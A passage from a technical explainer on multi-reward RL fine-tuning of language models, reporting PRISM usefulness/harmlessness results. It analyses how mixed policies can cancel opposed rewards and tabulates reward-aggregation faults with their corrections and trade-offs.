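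| Prompts | Usefulness, best alternative | Usefulness, PRISM | Harmlessness, best alternative | Harmlessness, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 3.03 | 3.17 | 3.49 | 3.65 |
| HH-RLHF | 3.03 | 3.14 | 4.03 | 4.15 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 4.79 | 4.86 | 6.34 | 6.36 |

PRISM improved both scores on every set, though only slightly on the last. An ablation on tool calling suggests the separate policies helped. Replacing them with one shared policy lowered accuracy from 53.5% to 52.6% on one measure and from 36.2% to 34.4% on another.

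However, training the policies separately does not remove cancellation when they are mixed. In the paper's derivation, an ideal policy for reward R multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^(ηR), where η is a constant. Mixing the policies multiplies these factors, which adds the rewards in the exponent, so with equal mixing weights the plain and vague warnings still tie. The negative policy doesn't break the tie, and because it penalises uneven scores more, it would favour the useless warning that scored 0.5 on both models.

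Mixing policies can still help, because each policy learns from its own reward even when the total reward is the same for every response. A developer who later finds that the mixture favours vague warnings can change the mixing weights without retraining. The drawback is that memory use and the number of calculations grow with the number of policies, and three rewards require four policies.

### Matching the correction to the fault

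The table includes corrections from earlier sections where they fit the fault better.

| Fault | Correction | What the developer needs | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component dominates because its scores vary more | Standardise each component, as GDPO does | Saved scores | A deliberately small penalty can cancel the main reward |
| Two components measure the same thing | Merge them | Knowledge of what each one measures | Separate good qualities lose credit |
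| A sound component has no influence | Raise its weight, use inverse-correlation weights or constrain its average | Saved scores and a check of its direction | Some weights can turn negative, and a trade-off that was right gets worse |
| A component points the wrong way on every prompt | Repair it, remove it or fit the weights | Labelled responses | A negative weight can fail when the responses change |
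| A component points the wrong way on some prompts | Repair it or use different weights for each type of prompt | Labelled responses of each type | Prompts assigned to the wrong type get the wrong weights |
| Easy points make up for a wrong answer | Gate them on correctness | A reliable correctness reward that some responses earn | Learning stalls if the gate rarely opens |
| An average hides one specialised harm | Block on the maximum score | Test texts for each harm | False alarms increase |
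| Unreliable components dilute a good one | Fit the weights, or use entropy weights if there are no labels | Labelled responses, or saved scores for entropy | Entropy weights can favour a component that gives almost every response the same score |
| The right trade-off is unknown or varies between users | Train separate policies and mix them later | More computing power and someone to choose the mix | Opposed rewards can still cancel in the mixture |
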